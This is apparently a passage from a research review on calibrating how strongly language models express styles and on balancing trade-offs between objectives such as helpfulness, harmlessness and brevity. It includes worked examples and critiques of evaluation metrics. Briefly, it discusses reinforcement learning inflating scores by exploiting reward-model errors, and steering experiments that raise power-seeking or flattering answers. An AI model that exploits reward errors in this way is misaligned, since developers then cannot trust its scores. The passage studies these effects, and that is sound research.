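With phrases calibrated for it, GPT-4 was off by less than one level on every quality. With ordinary adverbs, which are closest to what a user would type, its error at least roughly doubled, and on conciseness it did far worse than a model that ignored the request. Getting formality level 3 from GPT-4 took the phrase "Highly Inappropriate", which a user would be unlikely to guess. The good scores therefore show what a developer can achieve after calibration rather than what a user gets by asking for "very formal".

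Even with the selected phrases, GPT-4's individual responses typically varied by a level or more around their average, and by 3.4 levels for conciseness. The paper describes GPT-4 as better than the other models on every quality, but Llama 2 models did better on happiness and conciseness in its own results. It also suggests that larger models may control strength less well, yet says that the error falls as Llama 2 grows. Neither claim fits the average error over the five qualities, which was 0.96 levels for the 7B model, 1.04 for 13B and 0.96 for 70B.

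Zhou and colleagues also tried shifting the models' internal activations by different amounts. Prompting had the lower error in 12 of 15 comparisons.

These models are several generations old, but newer work also suggests that a word's effect depends on the model. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) inserted common adjectives into prompts for multiple-choice exam questions. The adjectives that mattered most for one developer's models were almost unrelated to those that mattered for another's. "Academic" was the most helpful adjective for OpenAI's o3 and the most harmful for GPT-4o-mini. Adjectives also strengthened, weakened or reversed one another's effects in GPT-4o-mini. However, the study measured accuracy rather than the strength of a quality, and the effects were tiny. For GPT-4o-mini, "academic" lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points at the start of the prompt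 and raised it by 0.9 at the end.

### Numbers and sliders

Instead of adverbs, a user can give a number. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, compared instructions such as "formality: 2/7" with a slider that changes how the model picks its next word. At each step their method computes the probability of every possible next word with and without the preference in the prompt. The difference in log-probability is the preference's effect on that word, and the slider multiplies it by a number $\lambda$:

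$$\log p_\lambda(\text{word}) = \log p_{\text{without}} + \lambda\,(\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose a cheerful word has a 1% chance of coming next without "enthusiastic" in the prompt and 2% with it. Then $\lambda = 0$ gives 1%, $\lambda = 1$ gives 2%, $\lambda = 2$ gives 4% and $\lambda = 3$ gives 8%, before the program rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. The method needs access to the model's probabilities but no training. With three sliders, it takes about five times the usual computation.

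Zhang and colleagues tested 35 style qualities on Qwen3-8B, setting one, two or three at once. A language model rated the strength of each quality from 1 to 7. They then fitted a line to the ratings, whose slope is the average rise in rating for each step up in the request. A slope of 1 is ideal. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the slopes were:

| Qualities set at once | Number in the prompt | Decoding method |
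|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| All tests | 0.31 | 0.58 |

Asking for 7 instead of 1 therefore raised the rating by about 1.8 points with a number in the prompt and 3.5 points with the decoding method, when it should have risen by 6. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, gave nearly the same overall slopes, 0.32 and 0.61. Both methods had weaker effects when controlling three qualities. Some of the loss may have occurred because the combinations contained different qualities, but some loss is also expected from the decoding method because it calculates each preference's effect separately and adds the effects together. If a user turns up both "playful" and "funny", the method boosts the same words twice, whether or not that is the right amount.

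The slopes for individual qualities also differ widely from the average. The slope for "tense" rose from 0.10 with prompting to 0.99 with the decoding method, while the slope for "friendly" fell from 0.34 to 0.10 and the slope for "generous" became slightly negative. A model trained to be friendly may have little room to become friendlier, though this wouldn't explain why turning the control down had so little effect.

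A slope is a poor measure of whether equal increases in the setting produce equal increases in the quality. In the test, the seven settings ran from $\lambda = -10$ to $\lambda = 10$, but the output changed little above about 3.33 (setting 5), so settings 5, 6 and 7 produced similar amounts of the quality. The researchers sensibly limited the slider in their finished system to values from 0 to 3, so the slopes in the table describe a different scale from the one users get.

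The judge's ratings agreed only moderately with those of three of the researchers on 126 outputs (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In a separate study, 12 people tried to match target texts using either the widgets or ordinary prompts. They met an average of 3.61 of four target preferences with the widgets and 3.31 with prompts. Each preference counted only as met or not met, so the study supports the interface but doesn't show that setting a slider to 6 produces a 6. Participants made 385 adjustments to 181 sliders, and people who can keep adjusting a slider don't need a perfectly calibrated scale. *DimSteer* (2026) goes further by offering writers sliders for qualities they haven't named yet. Moving one changes the model's internal activations.

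### Response curves

A developer who steers activations usually adds a vector $v$ for the desired quality, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. The same $\alpha$ can change behaviour by different amounts in different layers or models. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the same range of strengths applied about 2.5 times more force at layer 24 of a small model than at layer 22, and the text became incoherent. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical roles reduced flattery most clearly at a strength of 2,000 on Gemma, while some conditions on Qwen had already broken down at 500. That study also steered with random vectors, a useful check because any large enough push can change a model's behaviour.

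Researchers measure a dose-response curve, which plots the strength of the intervention against the behaviour it produces. These curves do not always rise steadily. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found three shapes among five traits. Autonomy and deference rose smoothly, then dropped sharply. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths, then settled into a new pattern at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, more strength only made the model ask the user less often, and no setting produced the intended behaviour. Neither the length of the steering vector nor how accurately the researchers could read the trait from the model's activations predicted the shape.

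How far steering can increase a trait depends on how strongly the model already expresses it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) distinguishes traits that a model already expresses strongly, traits that steering can amplify, and traits for which the method finds no usable signal. Loss of coherence also limits steering. On Qwen3.6-27B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that text quality fell at higher strengths when steering applied the same push throughout the response.

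In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the range of steering by moving activations along a curve instead of a straight line. On Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the probability of choosing power-seeking answers by up to 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for a straight line. But the straight line was better for humour, raising a judge's score by 54.9 points, compared with 28.2 for the curve. These results show how far the output can move, but they don't establish that half the strength gives half the effect.

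A developer who has measured the curve can use it to find the steering strength that produces a given amount of the quality. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) did this for simulated players in lottery and bargaining games. The researchers specified the point at which a player should switch from one choice to the other. They tried widely spaced strengths, then repeatedly halved the most promising interval until the player switched close enough to that point. Halving is only reliable if the curve only rises or only falls within the interval.

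*Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest test of this approach. They trained a module that shifts activations towards a described trait, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers from 0 to 100. For each of seven traits, they measured the response on ten questions and fitted a curve that could never fall. They then requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on ten new questions. For flattery on Qwen3-8B, the average scores were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5, so the steps were close to even.

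| Model | Targets within range, of 28 | Average error on those targets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 | 4.7 |

Gemma has the lowest error, but only on the half of the targets that its curves could reach. The module could strengthen a trait but not weaken it, so low targets were out of reach for traits that the model already expressed. For optimism, each model could reach only one of the four targets. The models also missed some reachable targets badly. For example, Llama scored 38.3 on hallucination (confidently inventing facts) when the target was 20.

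The targets are averages over ten questions with ten responses each. An average of 50 could come from a hundred moderate responses, or from fifty at 0 and fifty at 100, so a small error in the average doesn't guarantee the right amount in any one answer. The calibration also goes out of date when the module changes. After further training of the module for Qwen, the strength needed for a flattery score of 60 dropped from 1.49 to 0.87. Jin and colleagues remeasured the curve before using the updated module and didn't test how large the error would have been with the old curve.

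### Holding one strength fixed

In practice, a developer can't recalibrate for every prompt. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets each steering method's strength once, on separate calibration data, and keeps it for every later test. A method must pass three "gates": it must change the target behaviour on ordinary prompts, preserve the model's general abilities, and keep working when the prompt changes, for example through role instructions, new templates, translation or encoded text. The benchmark tests eight behaviours, including refusal and hallucination, all with multiple-choice questions.

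The effect of a method depended heavily on the model. On the hallucination questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the intended option 58% of the time without steering. A common method, which adds the average difference between activations for contrasting examples, raised this to 84%. The same method raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate only from 52% to 56%. Another method lowered Llama's rate to 28%. Small changes to the prompt also weakened successful steering. The first method's control score on the Llama model fell from 0.78 to 0.67 when Ding and colleagues added a role instruction, and to 0.72 when they used a new template.

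These losses are a warning about consistency, although the models are old. The second gate is harder to interpret because the rule for choosing the strength is based only on control over the target behaviour. It may select a strength that damages other abilities when a slightly weaker one would be a better compromise. And since the benchmark tests a single strength, it can't detect uneven steps, so a method that works like an on–off switch could pass all three gates.

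### Proportions instead of levels

A user can also express strength through examples. If seven of her ten choices favour the gentler answer and three the blunter one, a model might treat this as a request for a moderate amount of gentleness. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, test for this kind of response and call it calibrated steerability. Their reward model reads a set of example choices along with the two responses it has to compare. The researchers reverse a fraction $r$ of the examples, so that the rejected response becomes the preferred one. They then measure the share of held-out pairs, $\hat p(r)$, on which the reward model follows the reversed preference. The two should be equal:

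$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} |\hat p(r) - r| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} (\hat p(r) - r)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of fractions tested. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, and RMSE gives large gaps more weight. Suppose the researchers reverse none, half and all of the examples, and the model follows the reversed preference on 10%, 40% and 80% of the pairs, respectively. The gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.133 and the RMSE is $\sqrt{0.06/3} = 0.141$.

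Hong and colleagues used eleven fractions, from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. The examples were about safety, and the held-out pairs were about moral dilemmas. The ECE of their 4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.099 with 8 examples to 0.076 with 64, and was lower than that of an ordinary language model of the same size acting as judge. Some of the drop may be due to rounding, since a tenth of eight examples is not a whole number. If the researchers rounded to the nearest whole example, a model that matched the actual proportions perfectly would still have an ECE of about 0.027 with 8 examples, but only 0.003 with 64.

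A low score may not be the right goal, because a less accurate predictor can score lower. Suppose 30% of the examples are reversed and the held-out choices follow the same mix. A predictor that always sides with the majority is right 70% of the time, but it has an error of 0.3 on this measure because it never follows the reversed preference. A predictor that picks the reversed answer at random on 30% of the pairs has no error on this measure, but it is right only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$).

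The measure can penalise correct probabilities. In this example, a reward model might correctly give every pair a 30% chance that the reversed answer is the preferred one. But because it ranks the other answer first every time, $\hat p$ is 0 instead of 0.3. For a reward model to score well, its ranking must flip at different values of $r$ for different pairs, at the rate that makes the shares match.

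Over the eleven fractions, a predictor that follows the majority and splits ties evenly has an ECE of 0.18, and one that ignores the examples and flips a coin has an ECE of 0.27. In a further experiment with safety examples, a conventionally trained reward model with 32 examples in its input had an ECE of 0.26, about as bad as the coin flip. The full method reached 0.10. Most of that improvement came from a penalty that stops the reward model from becoming too certain, since the ECE was 0.25 without it. The method produces a graded response to mixed examples.

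Whether a graded response is useful depends on why the examples are mixed. If the patient marked three of her ten choices carelessly, the model should follow the other seven. If she wants bluntness about doses and gentleness about her prognosis, the model should learn which style goes with which topic rather than follow the majority or match the proportion. Matching the proportion makes more sense when the examples come from several people and the model is supposed to represent all of them.

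### Midpoints and equal steps

All these tests compare the output with a straight line, so they need a definition of halfway. For formality, halfway might be text that is neither formal nor casual, but anger has a natural zero and no natural middle. Zhou and colleagues chose the ends of the anger scale by inspecting examples, and a more furious top end would have moved the midpoint too.

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the prompt for setting 4 of 7 didn't mention the quality, so 4 meant the model's default, which isn't necessarily a medium amount. If the model's ordinary answers already rate 6 for friendliness, their rating can't match the setting. In the finished system, the middle of the slider is $\lambda = 1.5$, or one and a half times the effect of asking for the quality, so the middle position there isn't the model's default.

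People can disagree about what counts as halfway even for length, which has an exact unit. Halfway between 100 and 1,500 words is 800 if each step adds the same number of words, but about 387 if each step multiplies the length by the same factor. A reader would surely notice the difference between 100 and 200 words more than the difference between 1,400 and 1,500, although both are 100 words.

Elo ratings instead treat two steps as equal if the judge can tell their ends apart equally often. The human choices in the 2024 study support this as a measure of how easily people distinguish responses, but steps that are equally easy to distinguish need not feel equally large. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to ask people how large the steps feel. *Do You Hear What I Mean?* (2025), a study of synthetic speech, comes closer by having human listeners judge whether "slightly", "very"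 and "extremely" produce matching degrees of loudness, pitch, speed and emotion, and whether a voice becomes happier as the instruction goes from "satisfied" through "happy" to "ecstatic". The text studies relied on language models for most of their ratings, so their evidence that equal settings feel like equal steps to readers is much weaker than their evidence about order.

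## Can a model reach trade-offs between objectives that it was not trained on?

Suppose the patient wants shorter answers that still mention a treatment's risks, and a developer expresses this as weights on brevity and helpfulness. If the weights sum to one and vary in steps of a tenth, there are 11 possible weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Training a model on every weighting quickly becomes impractical, so a useful control has to work at weightings the model was not trained on.

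### Three ways to apply weights

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each weighting. Its original form multiplies the scores of several reward models by their weights and uses the total as the reward in RLHF. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, replaced the reinforcement learning with a variant of DPO, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO). It needs pairs in which people preferred response $y_+$ to $y_-$ on one objective, say helpfulness, and a reward model $r_2$ for the other, say brevity. The loss for one pair is

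$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta d - (1-w)\,m}{w}\right)$$

where $w$ is the weight on helpfulness and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The margin $m = r_2(x,y_+) - r_2(x,y_-)$ is the gap in brevity, and

$$d = \log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}$$

is how far training has shifted the model from $y_-$ towards $y_+$. If $w = 1$, the margin drops out and this is ordinary DPO on helpfulness.

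The fraction takes the place of the helpfulness gap $g$ between the two responses, because under the Bradley–Terry formula $\sigma(g)$ is the probability that people prefer $y_+$. Setting the fraction equal to $g$ gives $\beta d = wg + (1-w)m$, so training shifts the model towards the response with the higher weighted total. Suppose $y_+$ leads by 1 point on helpfulness and trails by 2 on brevity. With $w = 0.8$, its weighted lead is $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, and the model shifts towards it. With $w = 0.5$, its weighted lead is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, and the model shifts towards the briefer response. The direction changes at $w = 2/3$, where the two totals are equal.

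In a safety test, MODPO balanced helpfulness and harmlessness at least as well as reinforcement learning did, and each model took 4.0 GPU hours to train instead of 13.8. But Zhou and colleagues had to train a separate model for each of their six weightings of the two objectives.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, cut the number of training runs to one per objective. They trained a specialist on each reward, starting from the same model every time, and then averaged the specialists' parameters:

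$$\theta = \lambda_1\theta_1 + \lambda_2\theta_2, \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1$$

Averaging works here because the specialists stay close to their shared starting point, whereas it fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues also proved that some merge is optimal for a user if the user's preference is a weighted sum of the trained rewards and the merged models include all the best attainable trade-offs. The proof doesn't identify which merge is optimal. Someone who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 may need a merging coefficient other than 0.7, so they suggest either using 0.7 anyway or testing several merges on sample prompts.

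A single model can also take the desired trade-off as part of its input. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) scored every training response with several reward models and wrote the scores into the prompt. Supervised training on this data teaches the model what a response with, say, high helpfulness and moderate harmlessness looks like. Few training responses scored highly on several objectives, so they also had the model generate new ones, discarded those that scored below a threshold on every objective, and trained on the rest.

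To use the model, a developer has to convert weights into target scores. With two objectives, Yang and colleagues set the target at the highest training score for any objective with a weight of at least 0.5, and double a smaller weight to get its target. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 therefore become targets at 100% and 60% of the two ranges. Targets of 70% and 30% would usually miss the best trade-offs because the model can score higher on both objectives at once.

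He et al. returned to reinforcement learning and put the objective weights directly into the prompt. Their 2026 method, multi-objective control (MOC), rewards the model for the weighted total of its scores and penalizes it when its average scores are too far from the weights.

### Two meanings of a weight

With that penalty, the weights specify the proportions the outcome should have, rather than how much each objective counts toward a total. He and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated fisherman who divides his time between fishing and gathering wood, and on average collects 100 items however he divides it. If a weighted total counts wood at 0.6 and fish at 0.4, his best plan is to gather only wood. That earns 60 points, while 60 pieces of wood and 40 fish earn $36 + 16 = 52$. A person who set the control to 0.6 would probably expect some fish. In their experiment, training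 on the weighted total tended to produce lopsided results, while MOC came close to the requested proportions.

Maximizing a weighted total of the objectives cannot reach some trade-offs. Suppose a model could score (0.2, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.2) on two objectives. None of these outcomes beats another on both, but the balanced one never has the highest weighted total. At equal weights, it gets 0.5 and the others get 0.55. As the weights change, the best outcome therefore jumps from one extreme to the other. In language models, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model softens such jumps, because it makes the model's output probabilities change gradually with the weights.

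The proportions in MOC aren't ones that a user would recognise. The method rescales each reward by its running average and spread, so a target sets a position relative to that average. Under the published formula, a target of 0.6 is 0.8 standard deviations below the average.

### Covering the trade-offs and obeying the request

The Pareto front is the set of attainable outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so researchers plot the best outcomes they have found. They often summarise these outcomes by hypervolume, the size of the region that the outcomes match or beat, measured from a chosen reference point. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area.

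Suppose a model's outcomes at three settings are (0.2, 0.9), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.1). Measured from the origin, they cover a strip 0.2 wide and 0.9 high, another 0.4 wide and 0.6 high, and a third 0.3 wide and 0.1 high. The total area is $0.18 + 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.45$. It would still be 0.45 if the model gave the first outcome to users who wanted the third and vice versa, because the calculation doesn't use what users asked for.

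Kendall's tau does use them. It compares every pair of settings and checks whether the one with more weight on an objective also produced relatively more of it:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Another option is to score each outcome by the weights that the user requested and average the results, which is essentially the benchmark that Sorensen and colleagues sketched. Here are both measures for four invented controls, at weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the first objective:

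| Control | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau | Average weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the three outcomes as requested | 0.45 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Swaps the two extremes | 0.45 | −1 | 0.35 |
| Always gives (0.7, 0.7) | 0.49 | undefined | 0.70 |
| Moves only from (0.58, 0.62) to (0.62, 0.58) | 0.38 | 1 | 0.61 |

The control that ignores every request has the largest hypervolume. Kendall's tau reveals the swap but doesn't show that the last control barely moves. The weighted score separates all four, but using it assumes that a weight means importance in a total, not a share of the outcome. If a developer has the budget to train a model at the requested weight, the gap between that model's scores and the control's is a further check.

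Published results also show that methods with wider coverage don't always follow the requested preferences more closely. He et al. compared methods on humour and helpfulness using Llama-2-7B. Rewarded Soups had the smallest hypervolume, 6.10, but put every setting in the right order, giving it a tau of 1. Rewards-in-Context had a slightly larger hypervolume, 6.69, but a tau of only 0.78. MOC had the largest hypervolume, 14.18, and also had a tau of 1.

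Hypervolumes from different studies aren't comparable, since they depend on the reference point and the scale of the rewards. Rame and colleagues measured the area that their outcomes did not cover, so lower was better. On two summarisation tasks with LLaMA-7B, merging left areas of 0.367 and 1.176 uncovered, while direct training at several weights left 0.340 and 1.186. Merging reached about the same trade-offs with only two training runs, but the areas don't show whether each coefficient gave users what they had asked for.

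### New weights in one model

To test unseen weights, He and colleagues drew four random groups of weights and ran MOC on two pairs of objectives. MOC ordered the weights in every group correctly, so tau was 1 in all eight tests. Rewards-in-Context had an average tau of 0.9 on humour and helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness and helpfulness. Its scores move in steps of 0.2, which suggests five weights per group, so a score of 0.8 would mean that one of the ten pairs of weights was in the wrong order.

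This is good evidence that the control still works between training points, but the test is mild. Training used every tenth from 0 to 1, so no new weight was more than 0.05 from one used in training, and a model that treated 0.43 as 0.4 would do almost as well.

The evidence that quality held up is weaker. He et al. cite hypervolumes of 17.0 to 19.7 for humour and helpfulness at the new weights. These are higher than the 14.2 at the trained weights, but the researchers warn against comparing them because the new weights span less of the front. A narrower span should lower the hypervolume, so the increase probably comes from a different reference point. Without a figure for the trained weights measured the same way, the new hypervolumes can't show that quality held up.

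Control was weaker with three objectives. Across eleven weightings of harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, MOC's tau averaged 0.66, and was only 0.51 for helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context averaged 0.33.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested each half of MOC's training objective separately. Without the penalty, hypervolume fell from 10.9 to 6.3 and tau from 0.96 to 0.56. With the penalty alone, hypervolume was 1.9 and tau was 0.02. The penalty is meant to make the model's outputs follow the weights, but it produced no measurable control unless the model was also trained to increase reward.

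The study's comparison of MOC with an older method, MODPO, is unfair to MODPO. MOC has a hypervolume of 10.2 and MODPO has 3.7, but He and colleagues trained MODPO only at equal weights, so it produced a single outcome, which can't cover a front however good it is.

### Reusing models trained at other weights

In a September 2026 study, Tsoi and Dönmez asked how well a few MODPO models can substitute for models at weights that were not trained. They used Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, and balanced helpfulness against harmlessness. They trained six models, at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and tried three ways to serve users at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9: using the model with the nearest weight, averaging the parameters of the two neighbouring models, and using the nearest of only three models, at 0, 0.5 and 1. For comparison, they trained a model directly at each target weight.

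| Method | Average gap in helpfulness | Average gap in harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merging two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

These averages leave out the target of 0.5, which the set of three already contains. Moving from one of the six models to the next changed helpfulness by about 2.1 points and harmfulness by about 3.1, so merging missed by roughly half a step. The researchers couldn't detect a difference between merging and direct training in five of ten comparisons, or between the nearest of the six models and direct training in two of ten. Every target lay halfway between two of the six weights, which is the worst case for choosing the nearest model.

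The directly trained models are an imperfect standard, though. At three of the five targets, one of the neighbouring models was both more helpful and less harmful than the model trained for that target. For example, the model trained at 0.9 scored 4.75 on helpfulness and 11.97 on harmfulness, while the model trained at 0.8 scored 5.80 and 11.76. A reused model can therefore fail to match the directly trained model's scores and still serve the user better. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model once, so chance differences between runs may explain much of this pattern.

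A developer can also go beyond the trained range. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, trained one parameter update for helpfulness and another to lower the verbosity score. Adding the updates to the starting model with coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ gives a family of models, and the coefficients can exceed 1. Large coefficients are risky because a network doesn't respond to parameter changes in proportion to their size. Erdogan therefore replaced the network with its linear approximation around the starting parameters, the "tangent space", so that doubling an update exactly doubles its effect on the network's raw outputs.

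The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and varied the coefficients on helpfulness and verbosity in three sweeps. One sweep kept their sum at 1. The other two fixed the helpfulness coefficient at 1 and raised the verbosity coefficient from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 5. In the longest sweep, helpfulness fell abruptly with ordinary updates, from 50.1 at a verbosity coefficient of 1.5 to 39.2 at 2. With the tangent-space version, it fell gradually, from 57.1 at 1.5 to 44.7 at 5. When both methods had a verbosity score of about 24, helpfulness was 46.6 with the tangent-space version and 39.2 with ordinary updates.

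At low settings, the control mostly moved the verbosity score the wrong way, even though the front looks smooth. As the verbosity coefficient increased from 0 to 1, the tangent-space model's score rose from 54.0 to 59.3, then fell to 55.0. In the longer sweep, the score didn't fall below its starting value until the coefficient reached 2. A plot of the front doesn't show this, for the same reason that hypervolume doesn't.

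The scores also look unreliable. The setting (1, 0) appears in all three sweeps, and with ordinary updates its helpfulness score was 31.5 in one and 50.5 and 51.3 in the others. Erdogan always used the model's most likely next word, so the same setting should have given nearly the same score each time. The gap is unexplained, and it is larger than most of the differences between the methods.

### When do two objectives compete?

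Because weights matter mainly where objectives conflict, Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether a developer could predict, before running MODPO, which objectives would improve together. They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives and measured the conflict rate and score correlation for each pairing. The conflict rate is the share of untied response pairs on which the two objectives disagree, which is 77% for brevity and helpfulness. To find the score correlation, they had the starting model write one answer to each prompt, used a reward model to score the answers on both objectives, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

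Four of the objectives came from HelpSteer, where people rated the responses, and three came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated them. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on the HelpSteer objectives and Alpaca-7B on the UltraFeedback ones, using five or six weights for each pair of objectives. For verbosity, they trained once towards longer answers and once towards shorter ones.

| Objective paired with helpfulness | Ratings by | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
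|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 0.03 | All 5 |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 0.07 | All 5 |
| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity, longer | People | −0.16 | 0.23 | 1 of 6 |
| Verbosity, shorter | People | 0.16 | 0.77 | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.18 | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.16 | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.19 | None |

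The measurements predicted the outcome well on the human ratings, where objectives with high correlation and low conflict improved together and brevity traded off against helpfulness. They failed on the GPT-4 ratings, where the second objective got worse at every weight even though all three correlations were above 0.8.

The failure had a lot to do with length and repetition. The starting model for UltraFeedback averaged 234 words per answer, while some of the trained models averaged more than 900, and over 95% of their answers repeated a four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with a repetition penalty. The answers became less than half as long, and scores on both objectives rose by more than 0.1 on average, on a scale where the starting model had scored 0.43 for helpfulness. Answers from the HelpSteer models also became much shorter, but their scores hardly moved.

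When the new scores are compared with the starting model's under the same repetition penalty, honesty and instruction-following now improve along with helpfulness at every weight. Truthfulness still falls, from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574, so repetition doesn't explain every decline. The HelpSteer results change too. With the penalty, the starting model's helpfulness falls from 0.621 to 0.600. Against that baseline, the scores for complexity and longer answers improve along with helpfulness at every weight, despite correlations near or below zero. Only shorter answers still involve a trade-off. The conflict rate correctly identifies that case, but the score correlation now predicts very little.

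The penalised answers may be better, or the reward model may mark repetition down more than readers would. The same reward model scored both versions, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's ratings rise with length more than people's do, so models trained on those ratings would learn to write longer answers.

The training data can also change a weight's effect. When Tsoi and Dönmez dropped long examples, only about a third of the HelpSteer pairs remained. At a weight of 0.6, the helpfulness score of the model for helpfulness and correctness fell slightly, from 0.628 to 0.621. With nearly all the pairs, the same weight raised the score from 0.621 to 0.675.

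### Scoring with the reward model used in training

A reward model's score is an imperfect estimate of quality. Suppose four responses are equally good and deserve a 5, but the reward model gives them 4, 4.5, 5.5 and 6. Picking the highest-scoring response gives a score of 6, one point above the average, although that response is no better than the others. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over thousands of updates, because it reinforces whatever earned a high score, including responses the reward model overrated. A second evaluator with different errors would reveal some of this false gain, all of which the original reward model would score as real improvement.

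When Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on long answers to questions, they graded the responses with reward models that the methods had already used. One comparison method, best-of-N sampling, chose its responses with these reward models, so they called it an "unfair oracle" and left it out of the main comparison. The methods they kept had also used the reward models in training, though less directly. Their safety experiments were less affected by this problem. In one, they treated two reward models as the true preferences and used them to label the training data, so a high score was correct by definition. In another, they trained on human preferences and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge the responses, which gave a front of similar shape.

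He and colleagues report scores only from the reward models used to train MOC, and they acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. Score inflation could also favour some methods over others. MOC is trained to raise its scores through reinforcement learning, while Rewards-in-Context is trained to imitate scored examples, so part of MOC's lead in hypervolume may come from exploiting the reward models' errors more thoroughly.

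One of the paper's examples gives some reason for concern. The prompt was how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping, and humour and helpfulness were each weighted 0.5. The model recommended "enchantments, like regeneration to ward off pain" and armour to protect "your scaley skintemps". Few readers would find this helpful, and it isn't obviously funny, but the paper presents it as balancing the two objectives and meeting human expectations.

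Using a different reward model for the test helps only if its errors are different. Tsoi and Dönmez point out that their evaluators were trained partly on the same families of data as the models under test. Erdogan's evaluator has the same weakness. Any bias the ratings share, such as one toward long answers, can then affect both the training and the test.

### New objectives

The proof by Rame and colleagues covers only weighted sums of the trained rewards, so it does not apply to a new objective, such as the patient's wish for tact.

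Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early claim to handle unseen objectives with *MetaAligner*, a separate model that rewrites another model's answers. Its input includes a list of objectives in words, and it is trained on pairs of answers in which one is better than, or equal to, the other on the listed objectives. Because the objectives are text, a developer can add a new description without further training. The list specifies which qualities to improve but not by how much, so the developer loses the fine control that weights are meant to give.

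Yang and colleagues trained MetaAligner on instruction-following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, and used it to rewrite answers from Llama-2-Chat-70B. They added six further objectives one at a time: specific, factual, readable, fair, repeat and length. GPT-4 compared each rewrite with a reference answer. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the win rate rose by 25 percentage points on "specific", 17.5 on "readable" and 14.5 on "factual". With all ten objectives included, the 7-billion version won 48.5% of comparisons on the six new ones, and the 13-billion version won 61%. The smallest version, with 1.1 billion parameters, improved little on most of them. Adding "fair" made the answers from both larger versions less readable and less factual.

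Win rates on an objective typically jumped when its description was added to the list, which suggests that MetaAligner was using the descriptions and not just improving answers in general. It is less clear how new the objectives were. "Factual" is close to "truthful", which was in the training set, and specific, readable answers are usually more helpful. The preferences in the training data also came from GPT-4, so its standards for a good answer influenced both the rewrites and the judgments of them. Yang and colleagues say that six objectives are too few to show clearly how the method would do on others.

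## Can a model follow a description of values or style that it has not met before?

If a patient states her preference in words, such as "be gentle with bad news, but don't hide the numbers", the model can be set up without a tact score. But researchers need another way to tell whether the model did what she asked.

### Moving a model away from its defaults

In their 2024 benchmark, Miehling and colleagues treat a model's behaviour on a trait, such as agreeableness, as a distribution of scores, because its answers vary from prompt to prompt. Steering succeeds to the extent that it shifts this distribution.

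The researchers took 32 traits from a dataset Anthropic published in 2022. Each trait comes with statements that express it ("It is important to be kind") and statements that express its opposite ("I am cold and aloof"). To steer a model, they put $k$ statements from one side into its system prompt as principles to follow. They then showed it other statements about the same trait and asked for a yes or no on whether it would say each one. The system prompt never names the trait, so the model has to infer it.

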